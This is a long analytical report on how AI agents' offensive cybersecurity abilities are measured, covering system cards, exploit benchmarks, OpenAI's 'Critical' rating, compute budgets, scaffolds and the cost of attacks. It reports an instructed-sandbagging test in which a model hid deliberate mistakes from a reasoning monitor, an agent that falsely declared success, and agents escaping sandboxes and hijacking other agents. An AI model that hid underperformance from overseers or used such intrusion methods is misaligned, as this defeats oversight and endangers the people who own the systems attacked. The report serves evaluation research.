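A developer usually publishes its findings in a model's system card, and it chooses the tests, decides how to mark them and writes the summary itself. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on SEC-bench Pro, among other benchmarks. SEC-bench Pro is a set of 183 confirmed flaws in two JavaScript engines, the parts of a browser that run a web page's programs. OpenAI found that the public marking program could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw, so it used an AI agent instead. The change was reasonable and OpenAI told the benchmark's maintainer, but its scores are no longer comparable with those from the public version.

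A higher completion rate can also reflect fewer refusals rather than more skill. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted security professionals, completes 95% of advanced security requests, while the ordinary model completes 1.5%. OpenAI trained the new version to refuse fewer requests, which probably explains most of the difference, though Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* presents it as a jump in capability.

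Contractors provide a partial check on developers' claims. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, designs its own tasks, but its clients include the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI has hired it, and it has also worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Як стартап Irregular з оцінкою $450 млн тестує ChatGPT і GPT-5*. Its posts can still add context to a system card. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, but only Irregular reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

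Government testers depend on developers for early access, though not for income. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. It also reports that CAISI's experts found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. The experts then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time.

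Developers are often the only ones who can test an unreleased model, so their own account of what it can do is often the only one available. Fortune (2026) reported that an unnamed OpenAI model played a key role in the July attack on Hugging Face and that the company has since deactivated it. Outsiders may never be able to measure what that model could do.

### From "High" to "Critical"

In late 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models might reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. Models at that level could help with complex intrusions or with developing zero-day exploits. OpenAI's best score on capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate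 Cyber-Threats*.

In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity capability, the first model to get that rating. A month later, GPT-5.4 became the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* (2026).

The next level, "Critical", came sooner than OpenAI seems to have planned for. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule it out for Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1 it decided that Astra did meet the threshold, which requires only one of two conditions:

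- Working alone, the model can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems that people actually use, and can write exploits that work against them.
- Told only the general aim, the model can invent a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from beginning to end.

A hardened system is one with extra protections against attack. OpenAI's summary of what Astra can do closely follows the first condition.

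By then the company had stopped using its own CTFs and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, two of the tests it had based its High ratings on, because models had saturated them. It relied instead on several newer benchmarks, tests supervised by its own experts, and Irregular's results.

### Exploits for known flaws

ExploitBench contains 41 flaws that Google has already fixed in V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. The agent receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, but no working example of an attack, and has to write an exploit. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running commands of the attacker's choice.

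GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning level OpenAI tested, so the benchmark can't measure further improvement.

The perfect score probably overstates Astra's skill, because the model may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different published flaw that was also present in the old software, exploited that one and received full credit.

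OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra's knowledge ends on April 30, so it could not have memorised them. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) later reported that Astra took full control in 31.5% of its attempts. Much of the drop from 100% could come from the scoring rather than from memorisation. ExploitBench gives an agent five attempts at each flaw and awards full marks if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts were independent, an agent with a 31.5% chance on each would succeed at least once in five tries 85% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some flaws are harder than others, but ExploitBench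 also gives partial credit for failures, which would raise the score.

ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known flaws, has stricter rules. The agent is told what each flaw is, but it gets no credit for partial progress, and an AI judge must confirm that it used that flaw rather than another bug or a shortcut. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research, scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

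Anthropic had found a similar ability in Mythos Preview when it tested the model on security patches. A patch reveals where the flaw was, so an attacker who can work backwards from it can target anyone who has not yet installed it. According to Digital Trends, the model produced working exploits for 8 of 18 patches to the Firefox browser. For 8 of 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, it wrote complete attacks that raised an ordinary user's privileges.

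These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because the flaws and conditions differed, but they do show that this limitation was already weakening before Astra at more than one company. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for security engineering, but that ranks it only against the company's earlier models.

### Finding flaws without a description

An attacker who wants a zero-day has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. To test whether GPT-6 Astra could do both, OpenAI's experts gave it a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel, along with their source code and some standard research tools. The model could use the web and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of itself that work on parts of a task. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research.

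Astra took control of the browser after 29 hours. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to keep a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. This took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the kernel and used one to gain greater rights on the machine, all within 12 hours.

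This is strong evidence that an agent can do long, original security research, because there was no planted flaw and the experts gave no technical help. It is weaker evidence of how reliably agents can do so, because OpenAI describes one success on each of two targets. OpenAI also withholds the products' names and the details of the flaws to protect users who haven't yet updated, so outsiders can't check the work until the makers have fixed the flaws.

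A test called Sandbox Bench gives a better idea of the success rate. Its 22 CTF-style puzzles are built around software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. The agent had the source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 10 puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Astra succeeded on four of the five environments for running code, but on only five of the 14 programs that read files and one of the three that filter outgoing traffic.

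Agents often have to attack software without access to its source code. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test built from 19 privately developed programs, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model is unlikely to have seen these private programs before, so the result suggests that unfamiliar software is now much less of an obstacle.

Understanding a program is easier than finding everything wrong with it, though. In a test without access to source code, the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws, more than GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack*. An attacker may need only one flaw, but a defender relying on the same model would have to worry about the roughly 60% it missed.

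### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 tasks, none with a planted flaw. The agent may have to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic setting. Irregular sorts the tasks by how hard it expects them to be.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 tasks) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 tasks | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

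The models came out about two months apart, so the improvement was very fast. The suite is still far from saturated, as GPT-6 Astra left 140 tasks unsolved.

The difficulty labels did not predict the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. If the percentages are shares of tasks solved, the totals imply roughly 40 Easy tasks, 100 Medium and 75 Hard. With groups of that size, Astra's better result on Hard could be luck. But a human expert's sense of difficulty may also be a poor guide to what is difficult for an agent.

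This matters for the Elite tasks, because they may not simply be the next step up. There are also only seven of them, so a model that fails them all could still, at the 95% confidence level, be able to solve up to about a third of similar tasks.

Irregular describes some of the flaws in general terms. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them on an up-to-date phone. It reverse-engineered the relevant parts of the phone's software and tested the attack on its own data before trying it on the target message. Testing first is useful in a live system, where a failed attempt could destroy the data or alert someone.

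A third flaw was in a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox for this task, so the attack would not have taken over an ordinary user's browser without another flaw to escape the sandbox. A solved task is therefore not always a complete attack on a product in its normal configuration.

### Why a "Critical" model can fail on every fully hardened target

The OpenAI system card that rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for its ability to break into hardened systems also reports that Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two statements are compatible, mainly because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI uses the word for a public browser release with its normal protections, while Irregular seems to reserve "fully hardened" for something stricter.

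The tests also ran under different conditions. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for up to 41 hours, with web access and dozens of subagents. Irregular's tests ran without access to the public internet. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because longer runs or better scaffolds could reveal more, and the same reasoning applies to Irregular's failures.

The two results also differ in what they measure. The Critical threshold concerns whether a model can do something at all, so a few successes matter a lot even if the model fails elsewhere. FrontierCyber measures how often a model succeeds across many targets.

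Whether the evidence satisfies the word "many" in the first condition is a matter of judgment. OpenAI's experts tested one browser and one operating system, although Irregular's results add databases and phones. The best outside support for the second condition came later, when both Astra models compromised AISI's hardened network, but Mathur notes that a setup error had placed the models further inside it than intended.

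OpenAI had some reason to be cautious in its rating, since wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. It also had commercial reasons to want its model to look powerful, but the rating delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted what customers could do with it. The rating is best read as a decision about which safeguards the model needs. FrontierCyber is a better guide to how an attack on a well-protected product is likely to go.

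### GPT-6.2 Astra

Test results differ on how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra. On flaws in V8 and Chrome from June to August 2026, it took full control in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5%, according to Infobae. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model, did so in 50.5%, so by November OpenAI's everyday model had an ability that was new in its top model in September. But thezvi reads Irregular's results as showing no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

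One possible reason is that the recent flaws had been public for months when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so its training data may have included them if OpenAI used data from the summer. The model may also have improved at attacking browsers without improving on Irregular's wider range of targets. Two months is a short time in which to expect progress on every test.

GPT-6.2 Astra found new zero-days in Irregular's tests, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. Again no model broke into a fully protected target, and 15 of the hardest tasks went unsolved, compared with seven in September. The larger number is stronger evidence of a limitation, because a model that fails all 15 is unlikely to be able to solve more than about 18% of similar tasks.

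Like a saturated benchmark, the official rating can't show how much the model improved, because both generations are rated Critical, the framework's highest level. Thezvi points out that OpenAI may need a fifth level.

Future scores could also be harder to trust if models can hide deliberate mistakes. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The model was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it held back in any security test. But OpenAI thinks it probably could not reliably detect a future model that held back on its own initiative.

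### Flaws that maintainers confirmed

The best outside check on a reported zero-day is whether the software's maintainers accept and fix it. Shivam (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown flaws in V8, and that Google fixed one of them, which received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Business Today reports that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated them high severity and began releasing fixes. Mozilla's security team is an early user of the model, so it may not be a neutral judge, but it has little reason to spend time fixing flaws that don't exist.

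The largest numbers are less fully confirmed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The company sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. International Business Times notes that independent verification has been limited so far. A working exploit is much better evidence than a suspicious piece of code, but one that works in OpenAI's laboratory may not work on the kernel versions people run.

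Maintainers can confirm that a flaw is real, but not how much of the work the agent did. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber as a tool and could choose targets, abandon unproductive leads and discard mistakes, whereas the experts who tested GPT-6 Astra on the browser could not steer it. A list of confirmed flaws also leaves out any false alarms that people had already removed. These discoveries are therefore good evidence that the models can find and exploit real flaws, but weak evidence that an agent working alone could separate real flaws from false alarms.

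## Experiments that change reasoning, compute or tooling

Rising test scores show that newer hacking agents are better, but the cause is hard to isolate because a new release usually brings a different model and longer reasoning, and testers often change the token budget or the scaffold at the same time. A few studies that changed some of these factors while keeping others fixed found large gains from bigger token budgets and better scaffolds, and a smaller gain from turning on a model's reasoning. None of these studies included an active defence, so the agents did not have to avoid detection.

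### How reasoning training could help

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones. If attempts in which it plans or checks its work succeed more often, both habits become more common without anyone having to teach them.

Suppose an agent finds a password on a web server. Before running another command, a reasoning model can list the machines where the password might work and start with the most promising one. If the login fails, it can consider whether the password is wrong or the machine doesn't accept that kind of login. After several failures, it can conclude that the password is probably out of date and try something else. A model that answers at once also sees each command's result, but has less chance to catch a mistake before acting on it.

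This training would make an agent quieter only if noise lowered its reward. A program that checks for a flag doesn't penalise noise.

### Reasoning on and off

The 2024 comparisons on Cybench and 3CB are now mainly of historical interest, and neither was a fair test of reasoning. On Cybench, the agent's short memory gave o1-preview little chance to benefit from a long plan. In the 3CB tests, safety filtering held back the o1 models.

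Deng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by turning reasoning on and off in three later models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro). They ran each model in five scaffolds, which gives 15 comparisons per test.

| Test | Effect of turning reasoning on |
|---|---|
| 104 web puzzles | 3 to 10 points higher in all 15 comparisons |
| 13 single machines | 1 or 2 more machines in all 15 |
| Company network of 5 machines | 1 more machine in 7, no change in 8 |

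Results varied by about one machine between trials, so any single difference on the network could be due to chance. But no score fell when reasoning was on, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of scaffold mattered more than whether reasoning was on. With reasoning off, the scaffold that Deng and colleagues designed solved at least 76% of the web puzzles with every model. None of the four older scaffolds solved more than 61%, even with reasoning on. On the company network, the new scaffold took over three machines without reasoning, while the older ones never took over more than two with it. The researchers were comparing their own scaffold with other people's, but the gap is large.

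Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Turning reasoning off leaves the rest of the training in place, so the comparison may miss much of the benefit. It could also exaggerate the benefit if a model trained to work through problems does unusually badly when it can't. A model that reasons also writes more tokens, so part of the gain may come from extra compute. The experiment is becoming harder to repeat because users of some newer models cannot turn reasoning off.

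Comparing different models is even less reliable. AISI measures its 4.7-month doubling time from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, but those models probably also had better training data and more practice with tools than earlier models. The timing is consistent with reasoning having sped up progress, but doesn't show that it did.

### What a larger token budget buys

Compute is easier to study because testers can give the same model more of it. For a joint study published in March 2026, AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular let them take up to 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed, and older models also benefited, though less.

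AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. In such a log-linear relationship, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That works out at about 5.4 points per doubling:

| Token budget | Success rate |
|---|---|
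| 2 million | 5% |
| 4 million | 10% |
| 8 million | 16% |
| 16 million | 21% |
| 32 million | 27% |
| 64 million | 32% |

The last doubling takes 32 million extra tokens, compared with 2 million for the first, and brings the same improvement. If the pattern continued, this model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to succeed 60% of the time. A bigger token budget can therefore turn an occasional success into a fairly common one, but making a mediocre agent reliable this way takes a very large number of tokens.

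The same pattern appeared on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Progress increased log-linearly with the token budget, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%. An attacker needs no particular skill to get this gain, because they only have to let the agent run longer.

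But the choice of model mattered at least as much. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. With 100 million, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, and if that trend held, it would average about 22 with a billion. Claude Mythos Preview, released about two months after Opus 4.6, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, so on this network the newer model improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have.

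Measured as time horizons, the gains look larger:

| Measurement | Budget | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model (80% success) | 2.5 million to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| AISI, trend for the best models (80% success) | 2.5 million to 50 million | about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex (50% success) | 2 million to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours |

AISI's 14-hour estimate and the higher Lyptus figure that The Decoder reported both extend past the longest task in their suites, so neither shows the models' exact limit.

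The effect also appears outside AISI's tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents at both attack and defence, and found that GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable became steadily more successful at attacking as spending rose. On defensive tasks, however, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls.

### Why newer models gain more

Extra tokens only help an agent that is still making progress. An agent that has lost track of its findings, or is retrying something that cannot work, will waste whatever it gets. Suppose that half of an older agent's runs hit a fatal dead end in every 2 million tokens, while for a newer agent this takes 20 million. Their chances of finishing then depend on how many tokens the attack needs:

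| Tokens needed | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 71% | 97% |
| 10 million | 3% | 71% |
| 40 million | almost 0% | 25% |

A test limited to 2.5 million tokens could include only the first kind of attack. The newer agent would look somewhat better, but the results would not show that it can also complete attacks the older agent almost never finishes.

Real tests have this problem because long tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have shown partial progress but no complete attacks.

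A low token limit also distorts estimates of how fast models are improving. For models released over the year to July 2026, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If a time horizon doubled every 4.7 months under the smaller limit, a 60% steeper trend would mean doubling about every 2.9 months.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) compares results from ten models on 71 CTFs, with five attempts per task. Newer models solved more of the tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens. The gains in solve rate and consistency were greatest on hard tasks. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

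Because token use has dropped, tests with a token cap can overstate progress as well as understate it. Some of the savings appear as extra ability, while progress on tasks too long for the limit doesn't appear at all. AISI's trend is steeper at 50 million tokens, which suggests that the understatement is larger.

Larger token budgets don't help every model. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before 100 million tokens, probably because it lacked the necessary skill. The newer version of Mythos Preview also stopped improving, but only after completing most of the attack.

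Larger token budgets also don't help with every kind of work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens and gained only 0.3 percentage points.

Feedback may explain part of the difference between tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models submit more answers added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they didn't. Raising the token budget from 64,000 to 5 million added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, feedback barely changed the gain from a larger budget. AISI's security runs always told the agent when it had succeeded, so they can't show how much of the gain would remain if the agent had to judge its own success.

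### Structured help with attacks on networks

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested how far a better scaffold could make up for a model's weaknesses. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines with publicly known flaws, and first gave models ordinary command-line tools. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt written with an expert's help, succeeded on only three networks, even though success required only getting at least one valuable file or machine in any of five attempts.

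In the networks whose logs the researchers studied closely, between 47% and 90% of this agent's tasks were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. It also got many relevant tasks wrong. One run filled the model's context with 54,000 tokens, including a single reply with more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

Their scaffold, Incalmo, takes most of the detailed work away from the model. The model chooses a general task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary software carries it out. A database records the machines and passwords the agent has found, and another program uses them to identify possible attack paths. With the same model, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, including 28 where it succeeded in all five attempts.

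The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version of Incalmo | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete, with ten different models | 6 to 9 of 10 networks, depending on the model |
| Model cannot consult the database or attack paths | 1 to 5 fewer networks |
| Model chooses detailed actions instead of general tasks | 0 of 10 with every model |
| Sonnet 3.5 replaces all the software that carries out tasks | 0 of 3 |

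Better memory helped, but having software handle the detailed work helped most. Small models using Incalmo also did better than large ones using ordinary tools. These results strongly support the engineering view for attacks that use known flaws. They are weaker evidence about the models' own abilities, because human experts had already built much of the necessary skill into the software.

Incalmo still had planning weaknesses. The three networks it failed on required scanning from both inside and outside the network, and the model didn't seem to account for the fact that the results could differ. In other runs, it stopped after getting one valuable file or machine, although the attack-path program could have shown it more.

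Later models have needed less of this help. In 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones using methods AISI describes as simple and general, and the Astra models built and repaired their own tools on Zero Energy. Those networks differ from the 40 networks Singer and colleagues used, so the comparison is loose. Running a 2026 model on the same 40 with ordinary tools would be a much better test, but nobody seems to have published one.

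### Adding memory to an agent that doesn't forget

If an agent gets stuck because it forgets, better notes should help. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested this on two versions of the hacking agent PentestGPT. In the older version, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 proposed commands and a person typed them in. The newer version ran on its own with Claude Opus 4.8. Both attacked practice machines with published solutions, and in some runs the researchers gave the agent a record of what it had already explored.

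The record didn't improve the outcome for either version. Opus 4.8 solved all three machines every time, with or without it. The older version had the record only on the easiest machine. It also solved that machine either way, but took almost three times as long to reason about each step.

This doesn't show that memory is unimportant. The newer agent never repeated a search, so the record had no forgetting to fix. The agent also already stored its findings in a database, so it's impossible to tell whether the model or the scaffold prevented repeated searches. Designers should check that an agent is losing information before they add more memory.

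Extra tools can make an agent perform worse. During development, the part of the agent that carried out tasks spent so many turns consulting the record that in one case it ran out of turns just before it could gain full control of a machine. The researchers then let only the planning part consult the record.

### From chatbots to agents

RAND compared people using chatbots with agents working on the same challenges. AISI commissioned the human part, a randomised trial with 157 participants run from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half the participants access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Most estimated effects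 were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

Because of their safeguards, the models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured what people could do with restricted models, not the most the models could contribute.

In the follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, while participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process stopped responding.

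The difference is large, but it has several possible causes. The models were newer, and they could run commands themselves instead of advising a person. The researchers also ran the agent, so the follow-up didn't test whether novices could install and use it. One model used progress that a different model had left on a target, so not every success was independent.

Letting the model run its own commands probably accounts for some of the improvement. Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges as an agent in the Hack The Box contest of March 2025, months before RAND's participants struggled with newer chatbots. But the contest's challenges were different from RAND's. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code on RAND's challenges would show how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

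### How agents' failures have changed

Transcripts can show whether particular bad habits are fading, but nobody seems to have counted those habits the same way across several generations of models. The available studies use different targets, scaffolds and definitions, so they give only a rough picture.

The oldest accounts emphasize that models lost context. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reviews 195 trials with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, and treats this as a major reason for the models' failures. According to Lovelace and colleagues, lost context was also the most frequent cause of failure in the original evaluation of PentestGPT, which may have included some of the same trials. *From Capabilities to Performance* reports that agents of that period also repeated malformed commands after error messages had shown what was wrong. A scaffold that structured the commands made this less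 common.

In 2026, Lovelace and colleagues examined three failed runs of the older PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5. The agent got stuck on variations of one approach in all three, but clearly lost earlier findings in only one. In another run, it found a directory whose name contained the password it needed, but overlooked the name and spent about ten rounds guessing passwords.

The newer version failed differently. In three runs with Claude Opus 5 on a longer target, it never gained access. It didn't repeat any task with the same objective, but it kept dividing the same two services into ever smaller things to examine. Two of the runs have no recorded exploit attempts, and the third has four. Three runs on one target are very little evidence, but they suggest that an agent can stop forgetting its earlier work and still fail to commit to an attack.

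Irregular's reports on successive OpenAI models show a similar weakness becoming less severe. Its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model knew the individual techniques but could not reliably order and adapt them during a long operation. GPT-5.4-Thinking completed some entire scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol still did worse on scenarios that required consistent reasoning over a long period, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on these about twice as often.

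There is less evidence on false claims of success. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 attacks by four models on a single target. One of them, a locally run coding model, most often failed by declaring the attack complete too early. The study compares models from different developers, so it can't show whether newer generations do this less.

It does show how easily failure counts can mislead. Claude's runs appeared to contain 91 refusals, but according to the logs, all of them were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers.

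A scaffold can also limit the damage from a model's false claims. The newer PentestGPT accepts a finding only if it matches actual command output. This keeps invented results out of the agent's records, but it doesn't make the model less likely to make false claims.

### How far engineering explains the gap

These experiments support much of the engineering view. Larger budgets, better tools and external records all turned failures into successes without changing the model, so at least some of the apparent limits of 2025 came from how people ran the tests. The evidence is strongest for attacks on networks with known flaws, where Incalmo raised the same model's successes from 3 to 37.

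But scaffolds and budgets can't explain all of the progress, because newer models also did better with the same scaffold and budget. Later models also seem able to do much of the work that Incalmo's designers had to program in 2025. Not every planning failure has a simple engineering fix, however. Opus 5 had a separate planner and a database of its findings, the kind of help that Deng and colleagues recommended, and still never settled on an attack. Deng and colleagues' planner also estimates how difficult each path is, which might have helped.

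The adversarial view remains largely untested, because none of the targets had an active defence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model did worse when it had to make quick decisions, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the same problem in a model released in July 2026. This weakness could matter a great deal against active defenders. Longer reasoning and larger budgets may not solve it, because both take time, and an intruder may have little time once defenders notice it.

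## The cost of a successful attack

If nobody is watching the target, an agent that succeeds on only some runs mostly just costs the attacker more money. The computing cost of a successful attack fell quickly in 2025 and 2026, and by December 2026 a complete attack on AISI's hardest simulated network cost about $168. But most published figures count only the cost of tokens, which may be a small part of the cost of a real attack.

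### Cost per attempt and cost per success

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average:

expected cost per success = *c* / *p*

AISI reports that a 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version in 6 of 10. If their runs had also cost $85, each complete attack would have cost about $283 with the first version and $142 with the newer one, including failed attempts.

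This example is only illustrative, because the price and the success rate come from different models and a run that succeeds early uses fewer tokens. The success rate is also very rough, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a cost per success of anywhere from $130 to $1,270. Opus 4.6 never completed the attack in its ten runs, which cost about $850 in total.

An attacker who needs to be fairly sure of succeeding has to budget for more than the average cost. At a 30% success rate, the attacker needs nine runs, or $765, for a 95% chance of at least one success. At a 60% success rate, the same chance takes four runs, or $340.

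The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. In the extreme case, the agent always breaks into three targets in ten and never into the rest. An attacker who will take any victim still pays $283 per success on average, but one who needs a particular company either succeeds for $85 or fails however much they spend.

The attacker also has to recognise failures. If checking each result takes $100 of a person's time, the costs in the example rise to $617 and $308. False claims of success therefore make attacks more expensive even when the agent's skill stays the same.

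Studies also differ in what they count as a success. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested an agent on packages of reusable JavaScript code. The agent cost an average of $0.084 for each package it exploited, excluding the failures. Dividing the total bill by the number of valid exploits gives only $0.050, because one package can yield several exploits.

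### Cheaper attacks from newer models

The earliest estimates come from 2024, when Fang and colleagues had GPT-4 exploit flaws that were already public. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) puts the cost at a few dollars per exploit, less than hiring a person. Later attacks cost more, but that may be because they target whole networks, which are much harder to attack than a single published flaw.

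Zero Energy, the hardened network with no planted route, offers the clearest comparison between generations. The median cost of a run fell 61% in about two months, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security. The newer model's fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget. Because every completed run succeeded, the cost of a run is also the cost of a success. The average could be higher than the median if a few runs took much longer.

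GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this network, so the formula gives no finite cost for it. Its true success rate may be above zero, but an attacker couldn't base a budget on it.

The record is longer for attacks on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that handle money automatically. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, measured how many tokens four generations of Claude models needed for a successful exploit. The median fell by 70.2% according to their text and 65.8% according to a chart caption. Either way, the newest model needed about a third as many tokens as one released less than six months earlier.

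That comparison covers only successful exploits, but the researchers also measured the cost of a search in which most runs find nothing. They ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated copy of the blockchain. Each run cost $1.22 on average, and the agent found two contracts it could exploit. The search cost $3,476 in total, or $1,738 per vulnerable contract found.

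The two exploits would have earned $3,694, for an average profit of $109 each. This is weak evidence that such attacks are reliably profitable, because one flaw accounted for about $2,500 of the revenue. Without it, the search would have lost more than $2,000. The researchers expected costs to fall, partly because an attacker could filter out unpromising contracts first. If a filter removed half of the contracts and kept the two vulnerable ones, the cost per success would halve even if the model did not improve.

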